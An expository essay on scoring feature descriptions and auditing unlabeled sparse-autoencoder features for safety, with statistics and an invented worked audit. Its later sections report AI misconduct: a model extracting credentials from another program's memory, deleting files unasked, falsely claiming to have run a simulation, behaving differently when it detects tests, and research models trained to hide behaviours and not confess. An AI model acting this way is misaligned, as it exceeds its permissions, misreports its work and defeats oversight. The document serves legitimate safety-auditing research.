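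An auditor can give every observer the same held-out inputs and check whether they predict better from 30 examples than from five labeled neighbors, or whether adding a coined word to the examples improves their predictions. Neither the intruder test nor plug-in evaluation allows this comparison. The intruder test uses no description, and plug-in evaluation tests whether a phrase changes a model's behavior, not whether anyone can predict it.

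### Four scores

In simulation, the observer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token or input. The score is the correlation between the predictions $s_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are standard deviations. OpenAI researchers introduced this score for language models in 2023, using GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to act as the observer. The correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 2 for activations of 0, 0, 4 and 8 get a perfect score of 1.

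Detection asks only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. If $y_m$ is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, and $\hat y_m$ is the observer's answer, the score over $M$ passages is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m]$$

which is the share of correct answers. Fuzzing uses the same formula, but each passage has some tokens marked, and the observer says whether the marks show where the feature fires.

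Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, because a description can be right about the tokens and wrong about the contexts. Suppose a feature fires on the word "return", but only in texts about tax. An observer who knows only that the feature fires on "return" would do well at fuzzing, but would do badly at detection if the test included texts about returning home. The researchers also estimate the cost of scoring 100,000 features, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the observer and 100 passages per feature, at about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

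Ablation scoring puts the observer's predictions into the network in place of the real activations and measures how much the output changes. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, define it for image classifiers as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_s(x)-L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_\mu(x)-L(x)|}$$

where $L(x)$ is the network's normal loss on input $x$, $L_s(x)$ is its loss with the predicted activations, and $L_\mu(x)$ is its loss with the average activation. Suppose the predicted activations change the loss by 0.1 on one image and 0.2 on another, while the average activation changes it by 0.4 and 0.2. The score is then 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Scale matters here, so Oikarinen and Weng first rescale the predictions using a separate set of images.

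A description with a moderate correlation can do poorly on this test. For the image classifier ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng's best descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 but an average ablation score of only 0.07. Three earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less. An auditor who claims that a description captures what a feature contributes to the output should also report the ablation score.

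### Predicting firing, edits and effects

All four scores depend on predicting when a feature fires. Asking an observer to predict how the activation will change when someone edits the input is a better test of whether the observer knows which part of the input matters. For text, the auditor could take two copies of a passage that activates the feature, delete a different phrase from each, and ask the observer which copy now activates the feature more.

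Predicting a feature's effect on the output requires different knowledge from predicting when it fires. An observer might know exactly when an apology feature fires but not which words it makes more likely. To test knowledge of the effect, the auditor could show two continuations of a text, one written with the feature's activation raised, and ask the observer to identify it.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score works in the other direction. A language model reads a continuation and estimates how likely the description $z$ is, given that text. The score is

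$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A score of 3 means steering typically makes the description about 20 times more likely. The researchers compared interventions of equal strength because very strong steering can make a feature's effect trivial to recognize. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores, so a good description of when a feature fires does not indicate that its effect will be easy to describe.

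### What people could predict about image networks

Two large experiments, from 2021 and 2023, tested people's predictions about units (single neurons or channels) in image networks. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit's activation. Each trial showed two copies of an image that strongly activated a unit in GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. A plain square covered the part that mattered most to the unit in one copy and the part that mattered least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

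Four groups also saw nine reference images for the unit, such as photographs that activated it strongly or synthetic visualizations. They were right about 67 percent of the time, whichever kind of reference they saw. A control group without references was right 60 percent of the time, so the references account for only about 7 of the 17 points above chance. A rule that chose the copy with more of the main object visible was right 63 percent of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the small gain, since the two lead researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

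In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict a unit's responses. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine vision models. About 76,000 of these passed every quality check. With natural reference images, people were right about 80 percent of the time, and none of the newer models was easier to predict than GoogLeNet.

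This was the easiest version of the task, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. The researchers then repeated the test with less extreme images on two models. Accuracy dropped sharply even when they took the images from the 99th percentile of activations, and it fell almost to chance with synthetic references. People did not always predict the same units well in the harder versions as in the easy one.

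An auditor can't use the same percentiles for a sparse feature, because a feature that fires in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts has an activation of zero at the 99th percentile. The equivalent test would choose inputs from different deciles of the feature's nonzero activations.

Some participants may have answered by matching images that looked alike. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the people in the 2023 experiment with a program that chose the new image most similar to any of the strongly activating references. Its agreement with people's choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50 and was lower in later layers. An auditor can use a similar program as a control for an exemplar set. If the program scores as well as the readers,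 their score isn't evidence that they did more than match similar examples.

People have also judged descriptions of language-model features, but Paulo and colleagues asked them to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts, on a four-point scale, rather than to make predictions. Fuzzing scores matched these ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, a person can agree that a description fits one text without being able to predict which other texts will activate the feature. The results from image networks may not carry over to language models, since comparing nine passages takes people much longer than comparing nine images.

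### How the choice of inputs changes the score

One unit near the end of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the strongest activations miss the animals. Oikarinen and Weng's method uses the unit's whole range of activations to describe it as a weighted sum of concepts, which includes dogs as well as snowmobiles (weight 2.78) and skis (2.60).

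Some invented counts show how the description "snow" could get very different scores. Suppose the unit fires, meaning its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, on 1,000 of 50,000 images. Snow appears in 96 of the 100 images that activate it most strongly, in 180 of the other 900 on which it fires, and in 2 percent of the images on which it doesn't fire. The observer predicts firing whenever an image shows snow.

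| Test images | Accuracy of "snow" | Accuracy of "never fires" |
|---|---|---|
| Half from the 100 strongest firings, half non-firing | 97% | 50% |
| Half from all firings, half non-firing | 63% | 50% |
| All 50,000 images | 97% | 98% |

In the first test, "snow" looks almost perfect because that test leaves out the dogs. In the last, it is slightly less accurate than a description that predicts the unit never fires, which is right for 98 percent of the images. Reports should therefore give two figures alongside accuracy, the share of the unit's firings that the description covers and the share of images matching the description that make the unit fire. For "snow", these are 28 percent (276 of 1,000 firings) and 22 percent.

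Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 passages where the feature fired, ten from each decile of activation, and 100 where it didn't. This gives weak firings the same weight as strong ones, but ten passages are too few for a reliable score in each decile.

Weak activations can strongly affect the output. When Oikarinen and Weng ablated the units of ResNet-50 one at a time, the 0.2 percent of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only about 1.5 percent of its effect on the network's accuracy and loss, and the top 10 percent accounted for 31 percent. The effect of a sparse autoencoder latent would be concentrated on fewer inputs, because setting a latent to zero changes nothing on inputs where it is already zero. The auditor can repeat the calculation for the latent being studied to see how much of its effect comes from the activations that the description fits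 well.

### Language models as observers

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. At the same rate, testing a dictionary of a million latents would cost about $3.6 million. Researchers therefore often use language models instead of people, but a language model may get a high score without using the description.

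Poché, Jourdan and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), which reports a replication of ConSim, a framework for testing explanations of text classifiers. In ConSim, a language model reads an explanation of a classifier and predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts. Half the test texts are ones the classifier got wrong, so an observer who always gave the correct class would match the classifier only half the time.

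The researchers first gave the language models only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without examples or explanations. The language models still matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. An observer who matched all the classifier's correct answers would still have to match 40 percent of its errors to reach that score. The language models apparently did this using prior knowledge of the task.

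Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four language models and lowered those of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry, while another gave only a list of academic terms that counted against "dentist". The average score was 71.2 percent with either method.

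Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly classified the texts themselves and made little use of the explanations. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. For example, explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Telling a language model to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

ConSim tries to prevent this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the observer has to work out what each label means. To test this, Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that only named the predicted class, for instance by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". These explanations contained nothing about how the classifier makes its decisions, but they scored higher than those from every real method because they revealed the hidden names. Banning the names would not fully solve the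 problem, because a synonym can reveal the same thing.

These experiments tested predictions of classes, not feature activations, and used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. An observer can't predict an unlabeled feature by solving a familiar task, because no such task has an answer that matches when the feature fires. But if all the firing passages are legal texts from a court archive and the others are random web pages, an observer may still be able to separate them without a description. The description "passages from the court archive" would also give away every answer in this test without explaining what in the passages activates the feature. Including similar passages from the same archive that don't activate the feature would expose both problems.

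Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to write and test a description, because a single model could make the same mistake about a concept both times, or use a code that people can't read. Using two models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both Gemma and Gemini treated "lack" as a request for short answers. A high score from a language model shows that the description is useful to that model. To find out whether people can use it too, the auditor has to test people on at least a sample of the features.

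### Controls and sample size

The simplest control is to give observers the same test without a description. A stricter control is to give them a description of a different feature, to check whether any plausible description would raise the score. In both cases, the relevant result is the gain over the control.

Suppose observers get 30 of 40 answers right with the description and 24 of 40 without it. The gain is 15 percentage points. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two shares and each group has $n$ trials, an approximate 95 percent interval for the gain is

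$$(p_1-p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

With 40 trials in each group, the interval runs from about −5 to +35 points, so the description might be very helpful or slightly harmful. With 400 trials per group and the same shares, it runs from about 9 to 21 points. If the true gain is 15 points, an auditor needs about 150 trials per group for an 80 percent chance of an interval that excludes zero.

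The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If ten people judge the same 40 inputs, the auditor has 400 answers, but all ten people will get an easy input right. Suppose each group gets its own 40 inputs, and answers to the same input have a correlation of 0.2. The 400 answers are worth only about 143 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 4 to 26 points. Adding new inputs therefore helps more than adding observers. Giving both groups the same inputs also helps, because the auditor can compare their answers input by input.

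When the observers are language models, Poché and colleagues recommend using several and reporting the results for each. An average over their four models would have hidden that one behaved differently.

### What a high score leaves open

Even a perfect score doesn't rule out errors on rare inputs. If an observer is right on all 400 inputs in a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent interval). That would be 7,500 errors per million inputs, and all of them could involve the kind of request that the safety claim is about, so such requests need a separate score.

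A high score also doesn't show why the feature fires, since several rules can fit the same inputs. If an observer's accuracy falls from 95 percent on ordinary passages to 50 percent on edited ones, the observer has probably learned the wrong rule.

A description that predicts well when a feature fires may be a poor guide to steering with that feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and scored each autoencoder on interpretability and steering. The interpretability score measured how well a language model could use descriptions of the latents to predict which texts activated them. The steering score measured whether steered answers expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

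The rank agreement between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The agreement was strongest for the autoencoders with the fewest active latents per token and disappeared for those with the most.

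Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.13 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2, and scores on the other two models also improved. An autoencoder's percentage improvement had almost no relation to its interpretability (rank agreement −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best. This doesn't quite follow, because an autoencoder that starts with a low steering score has more room for a large percentage improvement. They also compared whole autoencoders, so their results can't show whether one well-described latent will steer well. An auditor who plans to control a model through a particular feature has to steer with that feature and measure the result.

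## Deciding whether an unlabeled feature can pass a safety audit

An auditor who can predict when a feature fires and measure what it changes must still decide whether to leave it in the model. "This feature is safe" can mean that nobody saw it cause harm in a sample, that its effect is too small to matter, that it is irrelevant to a particular hazard, or that it is harmless everywhere. These claims need different evidence, and the auditor should make only those that the evidence supports.

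### Four claims an auditor might sign

To claim that a sample contained no harmful firings, the auditor has to define a harmful firing. An unlabeled feature has no known meaning, so the definition has to refer to the model's output. One option is to rerun each input with the feature ablated, and count the firing as harmful if the original output breaks a written rule and the new one doesn't. This misses cases where a backup feature takes over and produces the same harm. Counting a firing as harmful whenever the output breaks a rule avoids that problem, but it also attributes to the feature harm that other features caused.

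To claim that a feature's effect is too small to matter, an auditor needs to set a limit before testing and show that the effect falls within it. Finding no difference is not enough. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 2 of 1,000 prompts with the feature and to 2 of another 1,000 without it. The measured difference is zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.4 percentage points. If the limit is 0.1 points, the auditor needs about 15,000 prompts in each group to narrow the interval to that limit.

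The effect also has to stay small at every strength the feature naturally reaches. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, describes a feature for unsafe and risky code that was active while the model searched for credentials it had not been given. Suppressing the feature returned the model to ordinary ways of doing the task. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehavior and stronger amplification reduced it, so an auditor who averaged over strengths could find almost no effect.

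To claim that a feature is irrelevant to a specific hazard, an auditor needs to ablate and steer the feature on inputs where the hazard can occur, since it may not arise in ordinary text. Comparing two versions of a model can suggest which features to test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe earlier work that compared a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning and selected the latents whose activations differed most. A latent's absence from such a list is weak evidence that it is irrelevant, because Anthropic had difficulty finding a clear correlation between features' causal effects and how much their activations changed during post-training, the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

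A reassuring label would not show that a feature is safe. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview toward "peaceful" and "relaxed", the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

The claim that a feature is benign everywhere covers every possible input and every combination with other features. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so any sample an auditor could test covers a negligible share. The auditor would need a proof based on the model's weights and a definition of harm that holds in every setting where someone might use the model.

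### What a sample can rule out

Suppose a share $p$ of a feature's firings are harmful. The chance that $n$ independent random firings include no harmful one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no harmful case in 3,000 firings, the upper bound on the rate of harmful firings is about 0.1 percent. If the feature fires on one token in 10,000, a system that handles a billion tokens a day will produce 100,000 firings a day, so about 100 of them could be harmful without exceeding the bound. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't show that. Lowering the bound to one harmful firing a day would take a sample of 300,000 firings, all harmless, and lowering it to one a year would take about 110 million.

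These figures hold only if reviewers recognize every harmful firing. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.2 percent. The auditor can measure the fraction they notice by planting known harmful cases among the firings. The firings also have to be independent. If 3,000 firings come from 300 documents and those within each document are all alike, they count as only 300 independent samples, and the bound rises to 1 percent.

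### When the bound fails

The bound applies only to firings like those in the sample. Suppose that 10 percent of firings in deployment come from a kind of input that the sample lacks, such as a language the auditor left out. The sample doesn't limit the harmful share of these firings. In the worst case, all of them are harmful, and there are about 10,000 harmful firings a day instead of 100.

Inputs that are rare in the sample cause a milder version of the same problem. If 30 of the 3,000 firings come from medical conversations, the bound for that group is about 10 percent. If medical conversations make up a fifth of deployment, the feature could misfire about 1,900 times a day on them. The auditor should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of input that may become more common.

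A rare trigger is harder to deal with. Suppose a feature contributes to harm only when a particular phrase is present, and the phrase appears in one in a million firings. A sample of 3,000 firings has a 0.3 percent chance of containing it. An attacker who knows the phrase can send it as often as they like, so the sample can put a limit only on the estimated rate of accidental harm.

A model may also behave differently when it treats an input as a test. Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model was treating a conversation as a test. It found them in 7.6 percent of turns in simulated audits, mostly where the model's output didn't mention being tested, and in only 0.3 percent of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions. These rates are estimates because the main tool for reading the activations can produce false details.

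When the researchers inhibited directions related to awareness of tests and monitoring, an early version of the model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with misuse. Inhibiting random directions had a smaller effect or no clear effect. Test conversations can therefore produce different results from deployment, even if the texts look similar. Examples of the feature firing in real use are better evidence, if the auditor can get them.

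### Clearing thousands of features

Mistakes accumulate when an auditor works through a whole dictionary. If each pass has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, passing 10,000 features produces about 100 wrong passes. To be 95 percent confident that every pass is right, the auditor can divide the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally among the features, which leaves 0.0005 percent for each. This works whether or not the errors are independent. But with the same limit of 0.1 percent harmful firings, each feature then needs about 12,200 harmless firings instead of 3,000, or 122 million in all.

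A 1 percent chance that a passed feature is harmful is different from a 1 percent chance that the audit misses a harmful feature. If 200 of the 10,000 features are harmful and the audit misses 1 percent of them, it passes only about two harmful features. An auditor can estimate the miss rate by testing features already known to be harmful. Estimating the chance that a passed feature is harmful also requires knowing how common harmful features are, and auditors have little basis for estimating that among unlabeled features.

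If only the total amount of harm matters, the auditor can pool the samples. Suppose each of the 10,000 features fires 100,000 times a day, and the auditor samples 3,000 firings of each and finds nothing harmful. The pooled sample contains 30 million harmless firings, so the 95 percent upper bound on the total is about 100 harmful firings a day. Adding up the separate bounds for each feature would give a million, which is far too pessimistic. The calculation has to include every feature the auditor tested. If the auditor tests 12,000 features, drops the 2,000 that had harmful firings and pools the rest, the bound will be too low.

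### The hope of checking every feature

Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day list all the features in a model, an approach known as enumerative safety. The list would allow claims about every feature instead of a sample, and might reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They expected even a safe model to have features for deception, because a model that represents the world will also represent bad behavior. An auditor would therefore show that none of the deception features takes part in particular circuits.

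Researchers have identified superposition as the main obstacle to a safety audit, because overlapping features are hard to separate and count. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah calls superposition the question that increasingly seems likely to determine how much interpretability research contributes to safety. Sparse autoencoders have since produced long lists of features, but the lists leave some of a model's activity unexplained and change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. An auditor can use an incomplete list to find a dangerous feature, but not to show that there are no others.

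There may also be no list of features that covers everything a model computes. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, written in a personal capacity by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions the view that networks consist of features. If some of a model's computation does not divide into features, an audit that checked every feature would still miss that part. According to *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers have given up hope of one true technique, partly because attempts at useful work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. That assessment concerns progress so far and does not show that a complete list is impossible.

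### Features that are harmful only together

Even with a complete list, clearing features one at a time would not be enough. Suppose a model does something harmful only when features A and B fire on the same token, and each fires independently on one token in 10,000. They fire together on one token in 100 million, or about ten times a day in a system that handles a billion tokens a day. A sample of 3,000 firings of A has a 74 percent chance of containing no case where B also fires, so both features could easily pass.

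Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, so the auditor can test only a small share of them. Good candidates for testing are features that often fire together or that influence the same later feature in an attribution graph. Testing only these will miss harmful combinations that are rare or that the graph does not show.

Ordinary features can be active during a bad action. In one case, Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials, and it eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code fired during this attempt. So did features for persisting after failure, using a fallback method and changing approach, which would look harmless or even helpful in most samples. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of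 the risk. The features' activity fits that explanation, but it doesn't show which combination, if any, caused the action.

Software engineers have a related problem with optional program functions, which they also call features. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) presents a tool that combines these functions, inserts checks for stated safety rules into the code, and searches for violations. An auditor of a neural network has no equivalent rules to check, because nobody has written down which combinations of activations are unsafe.

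### Auditing models with planted behaviors

Researchers can test audits on models they have trained to misbehave. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained each behavior in with either conversations that showed it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. They took some of their auditing techniques from a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues. One asks a model to write the user's next message, in the hope that it will reveal what it hides as an assistant.

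The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behavior. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool used a separate language model to write varied openings for the target to continue, and raised the rate to 58 percent.

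Tools that examined the models' internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained with documents and the weaker of the two methods for discouraging confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced relevant evidence, the auditor might underuse it, fail to separate it from noise, or fail to turn it into a hypothesis.

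This is discouraging for anyone who wants to find hidden behavior by reading features, but it does not test unlabeled features. The autoencoder tool showed the auditor only tokens whose 50 strongest features appeared to share a theme, and discarded the rest as probable noise. If a planted behavior depended on features that fit no recognizable theme, the tool might have removed the evidence before the auditor saw it.

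The results also show that a clean audit proves little. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden behavior of this kind, and follow-up tests always reveal whether a guess is right. If a run with the best tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5 percent. Repeating the run helps if the failures are independent, but the tool may miss some behaviors every time.

### System cards and safety cases

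Developers now examine the internals of some models before release, but mainly to investigate behavior. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features as practical tools. For Mythos Preview, it chose features that matched a list of concepts, including deception and unsafe behavior, and added others that stood out in particular transcripts. It then looked for training transcripts where these features were unusually active. A feature that matches no listed concept would enter this process only if someone happened to notice it.

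Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes another approach. A language model investigated transcripts using natural-language readouts of the audited model's activations, looking for differences between what that model represented and what it wrote. In one case, the audited model wrote that it had run a simulation, while the readouts indicated that it had made up the result. Behavioral monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, and the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic did not consider the patterns it found signs of significant misalignment, but acknowledged that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments. The card also raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

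The sections on internals in the April and September cards present evidence about behaviors and leave most of the model's internal activity unexplained. They do not certify any individual unlabeled feature as safe.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment for departing from long-established practice in other industries and for rarely being used to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism also applies to features, because Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. Evidence about a feature in one snapshot may therefore not hold for the next.

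Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to record what a decision-maker doesn't understand. For each gap, the decision-maker asks whether they understand the matter and whether their decision depends on understanding it. If the decision doesn't depend on it, they can record the gap and accept it. Otherwise they have to resolve it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to make the decision. The method concerns whole systems and does not certify features, but it suits an unlabeled feature because it lets the auditor admit not knowing what the feature means.

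The second question is harder, because a decision may depend on something nobody understands without anyone being able to tell. Causal tests can help answer it for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### Four possible outcomes

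An audit of an unlabeled feature can end in one of these ways:

1. **Pass for a stated use.** The auditor names the model snapshot, the users, the kinds of input and the hazard, and shows that the evidence meets a limit set in advance. Barrett and colleagues warn against a safety case that holds together only because its authors have narrowed the system's boundary. If users can easily upload documents, for example, a pass that excludes uploads is worth little unless the system blocks them.
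2. **Pass with monitoring.** This suits a feature that meets the limit but whose firings may change in deployment. Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. It then removed groups in which the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept. Nobody can make that judgment for an unlabeled feature, so reviewers have to look at what the model did. They should also review random firings, because harm may occur when the feature fires weakly.
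3. **Hold for more evidence.** The auditor states which result would change the decision, such as 1,000 harmless firings on a kind of input that the sample barely covered. The feature should not affect that use in the meantime, which may mean delaying the use.
4. **Remove and retest.** If the feature causes unacceptable harm, the auditor ablates it permanently and repeats the tests for the hazard and for ordinary performance, with a random direction as a control. Removal can backfire, since a feature that accompanies a bad action may also help to trigger a refusal. It also alters the model in which the auditor cleared other features, so those that interact with the removed one need testing again.

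### A case worked through to a finding

In this invented case, a company wants a language model to answer employees' questions about the company's spending rules. The model will process a million tokens a day. Latent 20417, which has no reliable label, fires on one token in 10,000, or about 700 times a week. The hazard is an answer that tells an employee to skip a required approval. The finance department catches most such mistakes later, so the company decides before testing that it can tolerate one such answer a week caused by this latent.

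The auditor draws 6,000 random firings from a pilot with real employees, with no more than one from each conversation, and reruns each input with the latent ablated. Reviewers find no case where the model recommends skipping an approval with the latent active but not with it ablated. They also catch 80 of 100 bad answers that the auditor planted. Given that detection rate, the upper bound on the share of firings that cause a harmful answer is 3/(6,000 × 0.8), or about 0.06 percent, which amounts to at most 0.44 harmful answers a week.

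Only 60 of the firings come from conversations with an uploaded document, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers in those is about 6 percent. The company expects such conversations to account for a fifth of the latent's firings later, or 140 a week. At that bound, there could be more than eight harmful answers a week, well above the limit.

Next, the auditor writes 400 prompts that activate the latent and tempt the model to skip an approval, and turns off the randomness in the model's answers. Ablating the latent turns one bad answer into an acceptable one and two acceptable answers into bad ones. The latent contributed to the hazard once, so the auditor cannot claim that it is irrelevant. Three changes are too few to show whether removing it would help or hurt overall. Ablating it together with each of the 20 latents that most often fire alongside it shows no larger effect.

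The auditor writes this finding:

> Latent 20417 passes with monitoring for typed questions about spending rules, in the model snapshot used for the pilot. The auditor does not know what the latent represents. Reviewers examined 6,000 random firings and found no case in which it caused advice to skip an approval. If use stays like the pilot, the auditor is 95 percent confident that the latent will cause fewer than one such answer every two weeks. On 400 prompts written to elicit such advice, it caused one such answer and prevented two. The auditor also tested it paired with each of 20 other latents, and makes no claim about other combinations or deliberate attacks. The decision on uploaded documents is on hold, and the company will block uploads, until reviewers have examined 1,000 random firings from conversations that include them. Each day, reviewers will examine the ten strongest firings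 and 20 random ones. The pass ends if they confirm a harmful case, or if the company trains the model further or gives it new tools or a new group of users.
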